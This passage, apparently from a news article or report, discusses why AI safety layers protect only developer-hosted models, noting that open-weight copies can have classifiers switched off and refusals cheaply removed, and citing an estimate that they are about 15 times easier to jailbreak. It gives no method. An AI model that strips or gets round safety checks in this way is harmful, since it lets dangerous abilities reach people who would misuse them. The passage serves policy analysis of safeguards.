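The layers also protect only models that the developer runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off a separate classifier and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so the institute expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay the spread of dangerous abilities but not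 prevent it. The delay would give governments and others time to prepare.
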